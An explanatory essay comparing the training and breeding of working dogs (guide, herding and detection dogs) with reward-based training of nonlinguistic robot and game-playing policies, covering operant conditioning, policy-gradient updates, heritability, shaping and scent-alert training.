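# What working animal training reveals about shaping behaviour without shared language

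## What working animals and reward-trained policies have in common

Working animals are trained by people to do practical jobs. Dogs, for example, guide blind people, herd sheep and cattle, and search luggage for explosives. Their trainers cannot explain to them what the job is for, so they arrange what happens after the dog acts, usually by giving food or play, and this changes the dog's behaviour. Psychologists call this operant conditioning.

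Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, uses a similar principle. A computer program acts, usually in a simulated world, a formula scores the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Engineers use it to make robots walk and programs play games. The program's policy is the learned rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. Many policies can't process language, so their designers, somewhat like dog trainers, have to shape behaviour without verbal instructions. How far the similarity goes is an open question.

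### Three jobs

In guide work, the blind handler chooses the destination and route, and the dog gets them both along it safely, as *Guide Dog At Work*, from the guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, explains. The International Guide Dog Federation's *IGDF Standards 2026* (2025) describe this work as behaviour an assessor can observe. The dog must leave enough room for both itself and the handler when passing obstacles. It must stop close to the edge of kerbs and steps so that the handler can work out what comes next. The handler decides when to cross a road, but the dog must stay put if a vehicle threatens a collision, even when told to go. Before a school matches a dog with a client, an instructor tests the dog's work, wearing a blindfold for part of the test.

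Herding is far older than the guide-dog schools. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* (Hall, Johnston and colleagues, 2021) traces the use of dogs with livestock back at least to ancient Greece, though it concentrates on protection, detection and assistance dogs. A herding dog gathers scattered animals, brings them to the handler and drives them through gates or into pens, while the handler whistles or calls for left, right, stop and approach. Success shows mainly in the livestock, which arrive together in the right place, without panic or injury.

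Detection dogs are trained to give an alert, such as sitting, when they smell a target. *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs* lists targets including narcotics, explosives, banknotes, electronic devices, blood, and the droppings of rare animals that ecologists want to count. Researchers measure a dog's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of targets it reports, and its specificity, the share of non-targets it ignores. If a dog searches 100 boxes, 20 of which hold the target, and sits at 18 of those 20 and at 4 of the other 80, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. Researchers also assess the alert itself. *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* measured how quickly the dog responded after recognising the odour, how precisely it indicated the source, and whether it held the response for two seconds.

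Detection is the easiest of the three to score because whoever hid the target knows the right answer, which is one reason it suits experiments so well. There is no comparable way to score a walk through a busy town.

### A dog learns to sit at a scent

A dog sniffs along a row of five tins, one of which holds a pad with the target odour. When the dog sits at the right tin, it gets a piece of sausage. Over many rounds, it sits at that odour more and more reliably. (*Building a behaviour in small steps* covers how a trainer gets the first correct sit.)

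A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely, and a punisher is one that makes it less likely. Both are defined by their effect, whatever the trainer intended. A sausage given to a dog for sitting is a reinforcer if the dog then sits more often. If a dog that has just eaten takes the sausage but sits no more often than before, the sausage did not reinforce anything that day.

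The dog gets a reward for sitting at one odour and nowhere else, so the odour becomes a cue that controls the sitting. Any signal can become a cue, including one the trainer never meant to give. If the trainer always leans forward slightly as the dog reaches the right tin, the lean may become the cue instead of the odour. Hall and colleagues call this kind of training discrimination learning, and they point out that a second process runs alongside it, in which the odour comes to predict food, much as a metronome did for the dogs of the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. In one experiment they review, dogs that had already met the odour as a predictor of food learned the detection task significantly faster than dogs that had not.

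A trained dog has generalised when it performs a behaviour with places, people or targets that were not in training. For example, a dog that sits when it smells an odour in a tin may also sit when the odour is in a suitcase, or when there is only a tenth as much of it. Rewarding correct responses during a test of generalisation would teach the dog the behaviour being tested. *Stimulus Control of Odorant Concentration*, a pilot study, therefore included 8 unrewarded trials with unfamiliar dilutions in each session of 40. The experimenters had already accustomed the dogs to getting a reward for only 80% of correct responses, so that a missing reward would be familiar.

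If the sausage stops for good, the dog goes on sitting for a while, then sits less, and eventually may walk straight past the odour. This decline is called extinction. Experimenters sometimes withhold rewards briefly on purpose. *Biodetection of an odor signature in white-tailed deer associated with infection* describes training dogs to detect a brain disease of deer, using what it calls extinction trials, in which the dogs were given familiar samples but received no reward or acknowledgement.

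Most of this vocabulary goes back to the American psychologist B. F. Skinner. In his 1966 preface to *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), Skinner named stimulus, response and reinforcer as the minimum needed to describe what an animal learns, with the animal's state of deprivation as a further variable. He wanted to measure the probability of a response. This makes his approach easy to extend to machines, because a policy is usually a rule for assigning probabilities to actions.

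### A policy learns to lift its foot

At each moment a policy receives an observation, a list of numbers that describes its situation. The walking controller in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) receives 47 numbers: the robot's rate of turning, the direction of gravity, the positions and speeds of 12 joints, the last action, a rhythm signal for the gait, and a three-number movement command. The policy uses the observation to produce an action, which for this robot is a set of target joint positions. The reward function then scores the result with a number. Here the reward is a weighted sum of terms designed to favour walking that is robust, natural and responsive to commands.

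One step's reward is a poor guide, since a stride that looks fine may end in a fall a second later. Training algorithms therefore work with the return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1.

The simplest way to learn from the return is the policy-gradient update, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992:

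change in parameters = learning rate × return × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the policy. The gradient is the direction of change in these numbers that makes the action just taken more probable. The return scales the change, and a negative return reverses its direction. The learning rate keeps each change small.

For example, a robot at a low step might lift its foot either high or low. Its policy has a single parameter θ, and the probability of a high lift is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training starts with θ = −1.386, which makes p = 0.20. On this attempt the robot happens to lift its foot high and gets across, for a return of 1. For this policy the gradient of log p is 1 − p, or 0.80. With a learning rate of 0.5, θ increases by 0.5 × 1 × 0.80 = 0.40 to −0.986, which raises the probability of a high lift from 20% to about 27%.

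If the robot instead lifts its foot low, trips, and gets a return of 0, the policy does not change. If the designer scores a trip as −1, the gradient for the low lift is −0.20, the change is 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.20) = 0.10, and the probability of a high lift rises to 21.6%. If the robot gets across with a low lift by luck, for a return of 1, low lifts become slightly more probable. The rule credits whatever action came before the return, regardless of why things went well, a problem familiar to dog trainers.

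The algorithm uses the return only to scale the change it makes to the policy, and the policy never receives the return as an observation. *Rewards earned without doing the job* discusses the separate question of whether a policy trained this way comes to seek reward.

Practical systems refine the rule in two main ways. They compare each return with an estimate of the return expected in that situation, so that only better-than-expected outcomes strengthen an action, and they limit how far one update can change the policy. Proximal policy optimisation does both, and is the dominant method for legged robots according to Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*. These systems also learn from far more repetitions than any animal trainer could ever run. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive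 Distribution Matching* (2026), 4,096 simulated robots practised in parallel until they had supplied 1.966 billion samples, or about 455 days of continuous walking at the policy's 50 decisions per second. The first generalisation test in the odour-dilution study took each dog 320 trials, although a dog's trial is a much bigger unit than one-fiftieth of a second of walking.

### Which systems count

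A nonlinguistic policy is trained by reward and neither takes in nor produces text. In 2026 the clearest examples are the controllers of legged robots. Frey and colleagues describe a widely used approach in which the policy trains entirely in simulation, on varied terrain and with varied physical properties, and then runs on the real machine. The observations are deliberately sparse, often including the shape of the ground but no colour image. The networks are also small, typically below 10 million parameters, compared with billions for language models. The policy in the 455-day example has three layers of 128 units, or roughly 40,000 parameters.

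Game-playing agents belong in the same class when they learn from the board or screen alone. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) is the classic case. It received +1 for each game of Go it won and −1 for each it lost (Crair, 2025, *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*). It went from no knowledge of the game to superhuman play in 40 days.

The definition excludes language models, even those whose training relies heavily on reward, such as the "reasoning" models of OpenAI and DeepSeek, because their developers can write a request in words and read a reply. It also excludes robots that act on spoken or written instructions, although part of such a robot may still qualify. Frey and colleagues describe a layered design in which slower modules plan and navigate while a fast controller moves the legs. If a language model in the upper layer turns "go to the kitchen" into three numbers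 for speed and direction, the controller receives those numbers and no words. The numbers work much as "forward" and "left" work for a guide dog.

### Two lines of descent

The German dog trainer Konrad Most published a training manual in 1910. Hall and colleagues write that military and police dog training is still based on it, though they consider many of its methods, which relied on compulsion, outdated. Mary Burch and Jon Bailey, who wrote a book on how dogs learn, credit Most with understanding reinforcement, shaping and chaining 28 years before Skinner's book. Their remark comes from an endorsement on the bookseller Dogwise's page for *Training Dogs*, which is weak evidence that Most came first. Even if they are right, Most's work resembles reinforcement learning more than it influenced it, because the computer scientists drew on laboratory research.

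The laboratory research began with the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in the 1890s studied how cats learn. Thorndike's law of effect holds that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely to recur in the same situation, and those followed by discomfort less likely. According to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*, the word "reinforcement" entered the study of learning almost 40 years later, with the English translation of Pavlov's work. Skinner then ran large-scale experiments on learning in which rats pressed levers for food. During the Second World War, Skinner and two students, Marian and Keller Breland, trained pigeons to steer a bomb towards a target. The military rejected the scheme, and the Brelands later founded a commercial animal-training business (Young, 2002, *Uncloaking the Magician*). By the Vietnam War, the same research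 was shaping a manual for training detection dogs.

Computer scientists took up the idea early and then dropped it. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would make its tentative choices permanent after a "pleasure" signal and cancel them after a "pain" signal. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, argues that researchers later lost sight of trial and error because they confused it with error correction, in which the learner is shown the right answer. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton returned to it in the late 1970s while examining a proposal that single neurons follow something like the law of effect. Sutton had studied psychology and was searching the literature on animals for ideas. "It's basically instrumental learning," he told Crair, using another name for operant conditioning.

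Their shared origin does not prove that animal training and reinforcement learning work by the same mechanism. Barto notes that the law of effect is controversial among students of animal learning, who have had to modify it, for instance to allow for differences between reward and punishment. Modern policies also adjust their parameters by backpropagation, which traces each parameter's share in the output. In Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Barto doubts that many people find this method biologically plausible. In the same interview, however, Barto and Sutton describe how an algorithm from their work on delayed reward turned out to match recordings of dopamine activity in the brain. *The New Associationism* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the closest kin of operant conditioning among the machine-learning methods it discusses. That seems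 about right. The two are most alike in the rule that links consequences to later behaviour, and less alike in what the learner brings to its first lesson.

### What the trainer cannot say or see

Designers of a reinforcement-learning system never tell it what to do in a given situation, as Sutton explained to Communications of the ACM. They only use rewards and penalties to show it how good its choice was. A dog trainer works under the same restriction. The trainer can say "sit", but the dog has learned that cue through the consequences of responding to it, and no string of such words would convey that the job is to keep explosives off an aircraft.

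A reward-trained policy never receives its reward function, even though an engineer has written the goal down in exact terms. A computer uses the function to score the policy's behaviour, and only the small adjustments that follow from those scores reach the policy. Similarly, the trainer's intentions reach a dog only through the sausage it is given or denied.

It is hard to tell what a working animal or a reward-trained policy has learned. A trainer cannot see inside a dog's mind, and although an engineer can print every parameter of a policy, 40,000 numbers are not a rule that a person can check. Frey and colleagues describe verifying the safety of such controllers as an open problem. In practice, both kinds of trainer infer what the learner has learned from its behaviour, and they can be wrong without any sign of trouble. A dog that sits at every loaded tin in the training room may have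 learned the smell of the explosive or the smell of the gloves the trainer wore to load the tins, and its score in that room will be perfect either way.

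## Choosing and breeding the learner

People choose a working dog's parents and plan how it will be raised before it starts training. Even so, a large share of the dogs that start training never go to work.

### Where working dogs come from

Many assistance-dog schools and some armed forces breed their own dogs. Others buy young adults or take dogs from shelters. Organisations with breeding programmes report their best results with dogs they bred themselves, according to Bray, Otto and colleagues (2021) in *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs*, a review of the field. Shelter dogs are cheap to acquire, but up to 80% of them fail, partly because owners often give dogs up for the same fearfulness or aggression that makes them unsuitable for work.

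A guide-dog puppy usually spends its first weeks with its mother in the school's kennels and then about a year with a family of volunteer puppy raisers, who get it used to homes, streets and strangers. The timing of the move seems to matter. In one guide-dog population that Bray and colleagues discuss, puppies that moved to a home at 12 weeks graduated significantly more often than those that stayed in the kennels until 13 weeks or later. A survey covering more than 975 prospective guide dogs found that those frightened by a person when young were less likely to qualify. Neither result proves a cause; for example, the frightened puppies may have been more timid to begin with.

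When the dog returns to the school, it has an entry assessment. Trainers at the Israel Guide Dog Center score each dog from 1 to 5 on the Behavior Checklist, whose 52 items include fear of strangers and recovery from stress (Solomon, Shamis and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models*). Other schools stage six potentially stressful events, including a sudden noise and a threatening stranger, and watch how the dog reacts and how soon it recovers. Many also ask puppy raisers to complete a questionnaire. The raisers have seen the dog in hundreds of situations but haven't been trained to score it, so one family may call a dog "very excitable" when another would call the same behaviour "normal".

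Auburn University in Alabama breeds its own detection dogs, and trainers there test each puppy at 3, 6, 10 and 12 months. They score how hard the puppy hunts, how possessive it is of a toy, and how it copes with odd surfaces and traffic.

### How many qualify, and why the rest do not

Zheng, Lazarowski and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral components define operational suitability metric for detection dog success*, followed 304 of the Auburn dogs. Of these, 190 (62.5%) went into service or stayed on as breeding stock. Only 24 of the 114 failures were medical. Matsumoto, Konno and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic dissection of behavioral traits related to successful training*, reported lower success rates for Japan Customs' drug dogs, with 66 of 127 German shepherds (52%) and 165 of 497 Labradors (33%) qualifying.

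Figures for guide dogs vary just as widely. About 70% of the dogs that enter training succeed, according to Bray and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of maternal investment, temperament, and cognition on guide dog success*, a study at The Seeing Eye. Solomon and colleagues found that 314 of 990 dogs in Israel (32%) became guides or breeders, but they counted dogs that went on to other assistance work as failures. According to the 2021 review, 50–70% of assistance dogs are released from training.

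These numbers are a poor basis for ranking schools. A large school can reject a doubtful dog that a small one would keep working on. Staff also make most of these decisions case by case, and schools rarely check whether a second assessor would agree. Schools release the weakest dogs in stages, as *Temporal consistency of behavior trait measurements in guide dogs* shows, so the success rate is higher when counting starts later.

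Most rejections are for behaviour. *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* (Riser, Russenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites a share of 65–77%, and a loss of at least $12,000 for each dog dismissed. Guide dogs tend to fail because they are fearful, excitable, or too interested in other dogs. Some of these traits are welcome in other jobs. In one study of military dogs, the successful candidates were the ones their raisers had rated as restless and prone to chasing shadows.

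In *Defining the Characteristics of Successful Biosecurity Scent Detection Dogs* (Moser, Brown and colleagues, 2023), staff who work with Australian biosecurity dogs said they want a dog that always wants more of its reward. One said that for a good dog, finding the target is "almost like its own reward". Staff also warned that people sometimes mistake a nervous dog's panting and restlessness for enthusiasm. They named poor emotional stability and trouble coping with stress as the most common causes of early retirement.

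A statistical model at Auburn correctly predicted the outcome for 74.3% of dogs, and the trainer's overall rating at 12 months was highly informative. Calling every dog a success would have been right for about 62%, so the gain is modest. Tests of young puppies are less predictive. *Behavioral and Cognitive Factors That Affect the Success of Scent Detection Dogs* describes their record as mixed, with only weak correlations in one study of guide and military dogs. However, an international comparison described in *Spotlight on Assistance Dogs* found that schools that used puppy tests had more dogs still working a year after training. Those schools may also have differed from the others in many other ways.

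Tests predict which dogs will fail better than which will succeed. A dog with a history of problem behaviour is unlikely to succeed, but a dog without one may still lack something the job needs. Trainers seem to notice some of these shortcomings even when the scoring has no category for them. Solomon and colleagues predicted outcomes substantially better once they added the trainers' written comments to the scores.

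### What breeding can change

Testing picks the best dogs from those available, while breeding tries to improve the next generation. How far it can do so depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from additive genetic differences, the kind that parents pass on reliably:

h² = additive genetic variance ÷ total variance

Heritability describes a population in a particular environment, so a value of 0.2 for calmness does not mean that a fifth of any one dog's calmness comes from its genes.

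The breeder's equation uses heritability to predict the result of one generation of selection:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the population they came from. For 17 behaviour traits in Labradors from two guide-dog organisations, Riser and colleagues estimated heritabilities from 0.08 to 0.21, with the highest for manners with people. Suppose a school's dogs average 3.5 out of 5 on that trait, and it breeds only from dogs that average 4.5. The selection differential is 1.0, so the response is 0.21 × 1.0 = 0.21, and the puppies should average about 3.71. Most of the parents' advantage came from upbringing, chance and scoring error, which the puppies do not inherit. For the least heritable trait, shrinking from a familiar person's hand, the same selection differential would produce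 a response of only 0.08.

Schools can do better by judging a dog partly on its relatives' records. From these they calculate an estimated breeding value, a forecast of what the dog will pass on. In Riser and colleagues' study, adding DNA data raised the average accuracy of these forecasts from 0.46 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. The method has worked very well for physical traits. The 2021 review describes a three-breed programme in which the share of dogs with "excellent" hips rose from 34–55% to 87–94% within eight generations.

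Small studies of behaviour can give very imprecise estimates. Matsumoto and colleagues estimated the heritability of qualifying as a drug dog at 0.84 in German shepherds and 0.17 in Labradors. The standard errors were 0.30 and 0.32, so the difference between the breeds could easily be due to chance.

### A mother's care or her genes

Parents can also influence puppies by how they treat them. In the Seeing Eye study, researchers observed 23 mothers with their 98 puppies for the puppies' first five weeks, recording how the mothers nursed, how much they licked their puppies, and how long they stayed close. A related paper, *Characterizing Early Maternal Style in a Population of Guide Dogs*, set out to check these observations of each mother against her behaviour in other situations and her levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

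The puppies came back from their foster homes at 14 to 17 months for tests. In one test, a dog had to work out several steps to reach a treat. In others, someone opened an umbrella in front of the dog, or it entered a room with a mechanical cat. Dogs that solved the puzzle quickly and were slow to bark at strange objects were more likely to qualify.

Puppies with more attentive mothers were more likely to fail guide dog training. Those whose mothers nursed sitting or standing did better than those whose mothers lay down. One of the researchers, Robert Seyfarth, suggested that puppies may benefit from small obstacles they can overcome, such as having to work for milk. Despite its title, the university's account, *Successful guide dogs have 'tough love' moms, study finds* (2017), notes that genetics could be a factor. Because the study was observational, it could not separate the effects of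 a mother's care from those of her genes. Swapping newborn puppies between attentive and less attentive mothers would help to do so.

Other results point the opposite way. For *Levels of maternal care in dogs affect adult offspring temperament* (2016), Foyer, Wilsson and Jensen filmed 22 German shepherd mothers in the Swedish military's breeding programme and tested the offspring at about 18 months. The dogs with more involved mothers were more interested in people and more at ease in strange places, though also more aggressive. Another research group found that attentive mothering went with bolder puppies among beagles in a breeding centre but with more stressed puppies in family homes. Before using these findings to judge its mothers, a school would need to know which of these populations its own dogs resemble.

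### Puppies that attend to people

Dog trainers rely on the dog noticing what they do. To find out whether this attention is inherited, Emily Bray and colleagues tested 375 eight-week-old puppies bred as service dogs, before they went to puppy raisers. The University of Arizona's *Puppies are Wired to Communicate With People, Study Shows* (2021) describes the tasks. An experimenter hid a treat under one of two cups and pointed to it. Both cups had treats taped inside so that the puppies could not find the hidden one by smell. In another version, a yellow block marked the correct cup. The researchers also timed how long each puppy looked at a person who was talking to it, and recorded whether it turned to a person for help with a sealed container.

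The puppies followed pointing better than chance from the first trial and did not improve with practice, which suggests that they were not learning the skill during the test. Very few looked to a person for help. Using the puppies' pedigrees, the researchers calculated that genetic differences accounted for more than 40% of the variation both in following a point and in looking at a face.

In *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, Cimarelli and Range (2022) accept that these behaviours are heritable but question what the tests measure. The pointing finger stayed close to the cup, so a puppy could succeed by going to the nearest interesting object. In the face-looking test, the puppy had nothing else to look at. Daily contact with people had also given the puppies a chance to learn. A talking toy in place of the person would have been a useful comparison.

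Two comparisons also support an inherited tendency. *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (2021) reports that dog puppies used human gestures better than wolf puppies did. *Effects of selection for cooperation and attention in dogs* (Gácsi, McGreevy and colleagues, 2009) compared 30 dogs from breeds that work in sight of a person, such as herding dogs, with 30 from breeds that work out of sight and 30 mongrels. The dogs from breeds that work in sight of a person were the best at following a pointing gesture. Whether puppies understand gestures or just find hands and faces interesting, the trainer starts with an animal that already watches them.

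### How much breed explains

Two large studies link behavioural differences between dog breeds to genetics. *Highly heritable and functionally relevant breed differences in dog behaviour* (Evan MacLean and colleagues, 2019) combined owners' questionnaires on about 14,000 dogs from 101 breeds with genetic data from other dogs of the same breeds. Genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between breeds, averaged over 14 traits, and for more than half in trainability and chasing. *Estimating the heritability of cognitive traits across dog breeds* (Gnanadesikan, Hare and colleagues, 2020) also found high heritability for self-control and communication.

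In *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (2022), Kathleen Morrill and colleagues surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs, many of them mixed-breed, and sequenced the DNA of about 2,000. Breed explained only about 9% of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies divided up different variation. MacLean and colleagues analysed differences between breeds, which largely excluded variation among dogs of the same breed, while Morrill and colleagues included it. If two equally common breeds average 60 and 70 on a chasing score, with a standard deviation of 15 within each, the variance is 25 between breeds and 225 within them. Breed then accounts for 10% of the total variance, even if the whole ten-point gap is genetic.

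Owners may report what they expect of a breed, which could inflate the differences in both studies. Morrill and colleagues also found that behaviour can be quite heritable without differing much between breeds, so their result doesn't count against selective breeding, but it does mean that a breed name is a poor substitute for testing the dog. Responsiveness to human direction, which trainers care about, was one of the traits that breed predicted best. However, both studies relied mainly on pets, and neither tested dogs with sheep.

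### Herding as interrupted hunting

A hunting wolf notices its prey, stares at it, stalks it, chases it, bites to seize it and bites to kill. The biologists Raymond and Lorna Coppinger described herding as a version of this sequence that breeders have altered. Border collies stare, stalk and chase intensely but seldom bite to kill. Cattle-driving breeds such as the Australian cattle dog keep more of the seizing bite and use it to nip heels. Good livestock-guarding dogs show little of the sequence towards the animals they live with.

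A trainer therefore does not have to teach a border collie to stalk from scratch. Sheep bunch together and move away from a stalking dog, and many young collies circle to the far side of the flock without being taught. The trainer brings the stalking and circling under control and attaches commands to them (see *Teaching commands and when to refuse them*).

Trainers usually don't use food. If the dog keeps its distance, the trainer lets it go on working the sheep. If it rushes in, the trainer blocks or stops it, and it briefly loses access to them. In 1959 the psychologist David Premack proposed the general principle that the chance to do something an animal is eager to do can reinforce something it is less eager to do. For a keen collie, approaching sheep is about as strong a reinforcer as a trainer could find, but it's hard to withhold. A dog that breaks away and scatters the flock gets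 its reward while the trainer is too far away to stop it.

Herding ability is partly heritable, though the estimate depends on the scoring method. In *Measuring herding behavior in Border collie*, Per Arvelius and colleagues (2013) studied scoring methods for Swedish herding tests and reported heritabilities of up to roughly 0.5 for some traits. Their results favoured describing what the dog does, such as how strongly it stares, over grading how good it is. A grade mixes several behaviours with the judge's taste, so breeders can't use it to select efficiently.

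Geneticists have begun to look for the DNA involved. Emily Dutrow, James Serpell and Elaine Ostrander (2022), in *Domestic dog lineages reveal genetic drivers of behavioral diversification*, analysed more than 4,000 dogs and found that variants typical of herding dogs lie near genes that guide growing nerve fibres. Hankyeol Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic evidence for behavioral adaptation of herding dogs*, found signs of selection in genes linked to cognition. In border collies they singled out EPHB1, which helps to wire the nervous system. These findings are statistical traces of past selection and don't show how any one gene affects herding. A trait like stalking probably depends on many genes.

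### When instinct displaces training

Inherited behaviour can also undo a trainer's work. Keller and Marian Breland, Skinner's former students, had trained thousands of animals when they published a paper listing their failures in 1961. They called it *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, a play on Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms*.

One raccoon had to put coins in a container to earn food. It was slow to let go of a single coin but eventually did. With two, it spent seconds and then minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the container without releasing them, much as raccoons handle the food they catch. A pig that carried large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" began well. Over the following weeks, it started to drop each coin, root at it, toss it in the air and root at it again, until it needed about ten minutes to carry four coins six feet, and making it hungrier made the problem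 worse.

The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Trained behaviour slides towards a strong instinctive behaviour that resembles it, even when the change delays or prevents the reward. At the time, this was hard to reconcile with reinforcement theory, which predicts that an animal will drop any behaviour that delays its food. Later work offers an explanation. Pavlovian learning happens alongside operant training, and through it an animal can start to treat an object that predicts food as if it were food. In 1978, Robert Boakes and colleagues produced a similar effect in rats, which began mouthing the ball bearings they had to deliver for food. On this view, the pig's trained behaviour drifted because it had learned that coins meant food.

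Sheepdog breeders faced the same kind of conflict, since stalking naturally leads to biting. They dealt with much of it by breeding from dogs that stopped before the bite, which left trainers with less to suppress.

### What engineers settle before training

A policy isn't bred, but its designers also make choices before training begins. They first choose an architecture, meaning the network's wiring and its inputs and outputs, which is a little like choosing a body and a nervous system. For example, many walking controllers output small adjustments to a standing pose, so an untrained network with outputs near zero starts close to standing.

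A neural network's wiring can encode skills before its individual connections are trained. *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) describes an evolutionary search for networks that work when every connection has the same arbitrary strength. Some of the networks it found could swing up a pole or make a simulated two-legged robot walk, with no training of individual connections. This built-in ability is close to an instinct. Ordinary robot controllers use plain layered networks, which have very little such knowledge built in.

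The next step is initialisation, which sets the parameters' starting values. These are normally random, but their size matters. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents and recommended making the starting weights in the policy's last layer about 100 times smaller than usual. This helps the policy learn without building in any knowledge of how to walk.

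Chance alone can produce very different learners. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Peter Henderson and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different random seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average results looked as if they came from two different algorithms. Engineers often train several policies and keep the best. This resembles a dog school's final assessment more than breeding, because no new generation follows.

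An engineer who picks the best of several training runs can use the breeder's arithmetic to estimate how far its score is likely to fall on a retest. Suppose 20 runs average 50 points in a test and the best scores 70. If 60% of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences between runs and the rest is luck, the best run should score about 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 62 next time. The engineer can then copy the winning policy exactly, whereas a school cannot copy its best guide dog, whose puppies inherit none of her training.

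Some AI training methods run over generations. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Max Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) trained 30 agents on a capture-the-flag game. Weak agents periodically copied the parameters of stronger ones, with small random changes to their settings. Those settings included how much each agent's training rewarded events such as picking up a flag. Selection depended on winning matches. This is the closest parallel to breeding a dog for its drives, because selection acted on what counted as rewarding, and each agent learned its behaviour from those rewards.

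Junhyuk Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, used the experience of a population of agents in many environments to improve the learning rule itself. The resulting rule beat rules designed by people on a standard set of Atari games. A new agent that uses it inherits a better way of learning, but still has no experience of the game it must learn.

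Pretraining gives a policy skills before it is assigned a task. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Bo Ai and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on about 1,000 computer-generated robot bodies. It could then control two real robots it had not trained on, one four-legged and one humanoid. Training on many bodies helped more than further training on a few. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) used recordings of human movement to pretrain a simulated humanoid, which could then perform new movement tasks without further training.

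Pretraining a robot's policy is more like raising a puppy than breeding one, because the policy gets its skills from its own experience. It is easy to mistake for inheritance because the pretrained policy can be copied, so a thousand robots can start from the same one, as if a thousand puppies had grown up in the same home.

The humanoid work also shows something slightly like instinctive drift. Its training method pulls the policy towards the recorded human movements, so the result can look more natural than the highest-scoring way to do a task. The designers chose the strength of that pull and could reduce it, which the Brelands could not do with the pig's instincts. A policy that starts from random parameters has no older behaviour to return to, and when it does something other than its job, the more likely cause is its reward function (see *Rewards earned without doing the job*).

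### What a randomly initialised policy lacks

A hungry dog already wants sausage before training begins, but a randomly initialised policy has no desires to build on. Its numerical rewards never lose their effect, whereas food does after a big meal, so the engineer doesn't have to search for an insatiable learner as detection trainers do. But the policy also lacks any eagerness to sniff or chase that a trainer could use. Its first actions are more or less random, and the designer has to provide the feedback that changes every one of them.

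A walking policy has no fear either, so it avoids one of the main reasons that dogs fail, which is too much fear. But it also lacks the protection that some fear provides. A dog that backs away from a roaring lorry is partly protected on its first day in traffic, before anyone has taught it about lorries. For a policy, the designer has to supply that caution, typically through penalties for falls and collisions, and the policy learns from them by falling and colliding thousands of times in simulation. The policy learns no caution about hazards that the designer left out of the simulation.

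The largest gap may be the lack of inherited attention to people. An eight-week-old puppy will go to the cup a person points at. The walking controller described earlier receives no information about the hand or the person. A camera would add images of both, but the policy would learn to follow the pointing hand only if doing so raised its return during training.

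## Building a behaviour in small steps

A young Labrador bred for detection work will chase a ball, but it won't sit and stare at a box just because the box smells of amyl acetate, a chemical that smells like bananas. A trainer who waited for the dog to do this by chance would have nothing to reward. So the trainer starts by rewarding something the dog already does, or will do with a little help, and then asks for slightly more.

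### Luring, capturing, shaping and chaining

In luring, the trainer uses the reward to draw the dog into position. If the trainer holds a ball just above the dog's head, the dog looks up and its hindquarters usually go down. Luring is quick, but the dog may learn to follow the ball and do nothing without it. To prevent this, the trainer soon makes the same movement with an empty hand, then a smaller movement, and finally none.

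In capturing, the trainer waits for the dog to sit unprompted and rewards it at once. This works well for sitting, which dogs do many times a day, but badly for behaviours they rarely perform.

Shaping suits behaviour that a dog would never produce in full on its own. The trainer rewards the closest thing the dog already does, and once the dog does that often, rewards only something closer. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, taught shelter puppies to touch a cone while the trainer stood almost six metres away. A puppy first earned food for touching a hand that held food, then an empty hand, then a ball in the hand, then the ball fixed to a cone. Next the trainer put the cone on the floor, removed the ball, stood up and moved back in stages. At each new stage, the trainer withholds a reward that the puppy has come to expect. In moderation this helps,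 because animals tend to vary what they do when a familiar response stops earning a reward, and some of the variations are closer to what the trainer wants.

Chaining joins several responses into a sequence that earns one reward. A dog searching a row of boxes has to sniff each one, recognise the target odour, sit, face the box and hold still, and it gets its reward, a ball, only at the end. Each part becomes the cue for the next. A trainer can build a chain forwards from its first part or backwards from its last. With backward chaining, the dog always finishes with the part it has practised most, so each new part leads into ones it already knows.

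### Teaching a scent alert

Lucia Lazarowski and colleagues at Auburn University set out a complete schedule for training a scent alert in *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*. They taught the sit first, away from any odour, using both luring and capturing. Once a dog was sitting reliably, the trainer added the word "sit" and faded out the hand movements. To move on, the dog had to sit within three seconds of the word, without a lure or a repeated cue, in eight of ten consecutive trials. Dogs that fell short got more practice. Dogs that were keener on the ball needed more trials to learn this step, perhaps because it is hard to sit still while excited.

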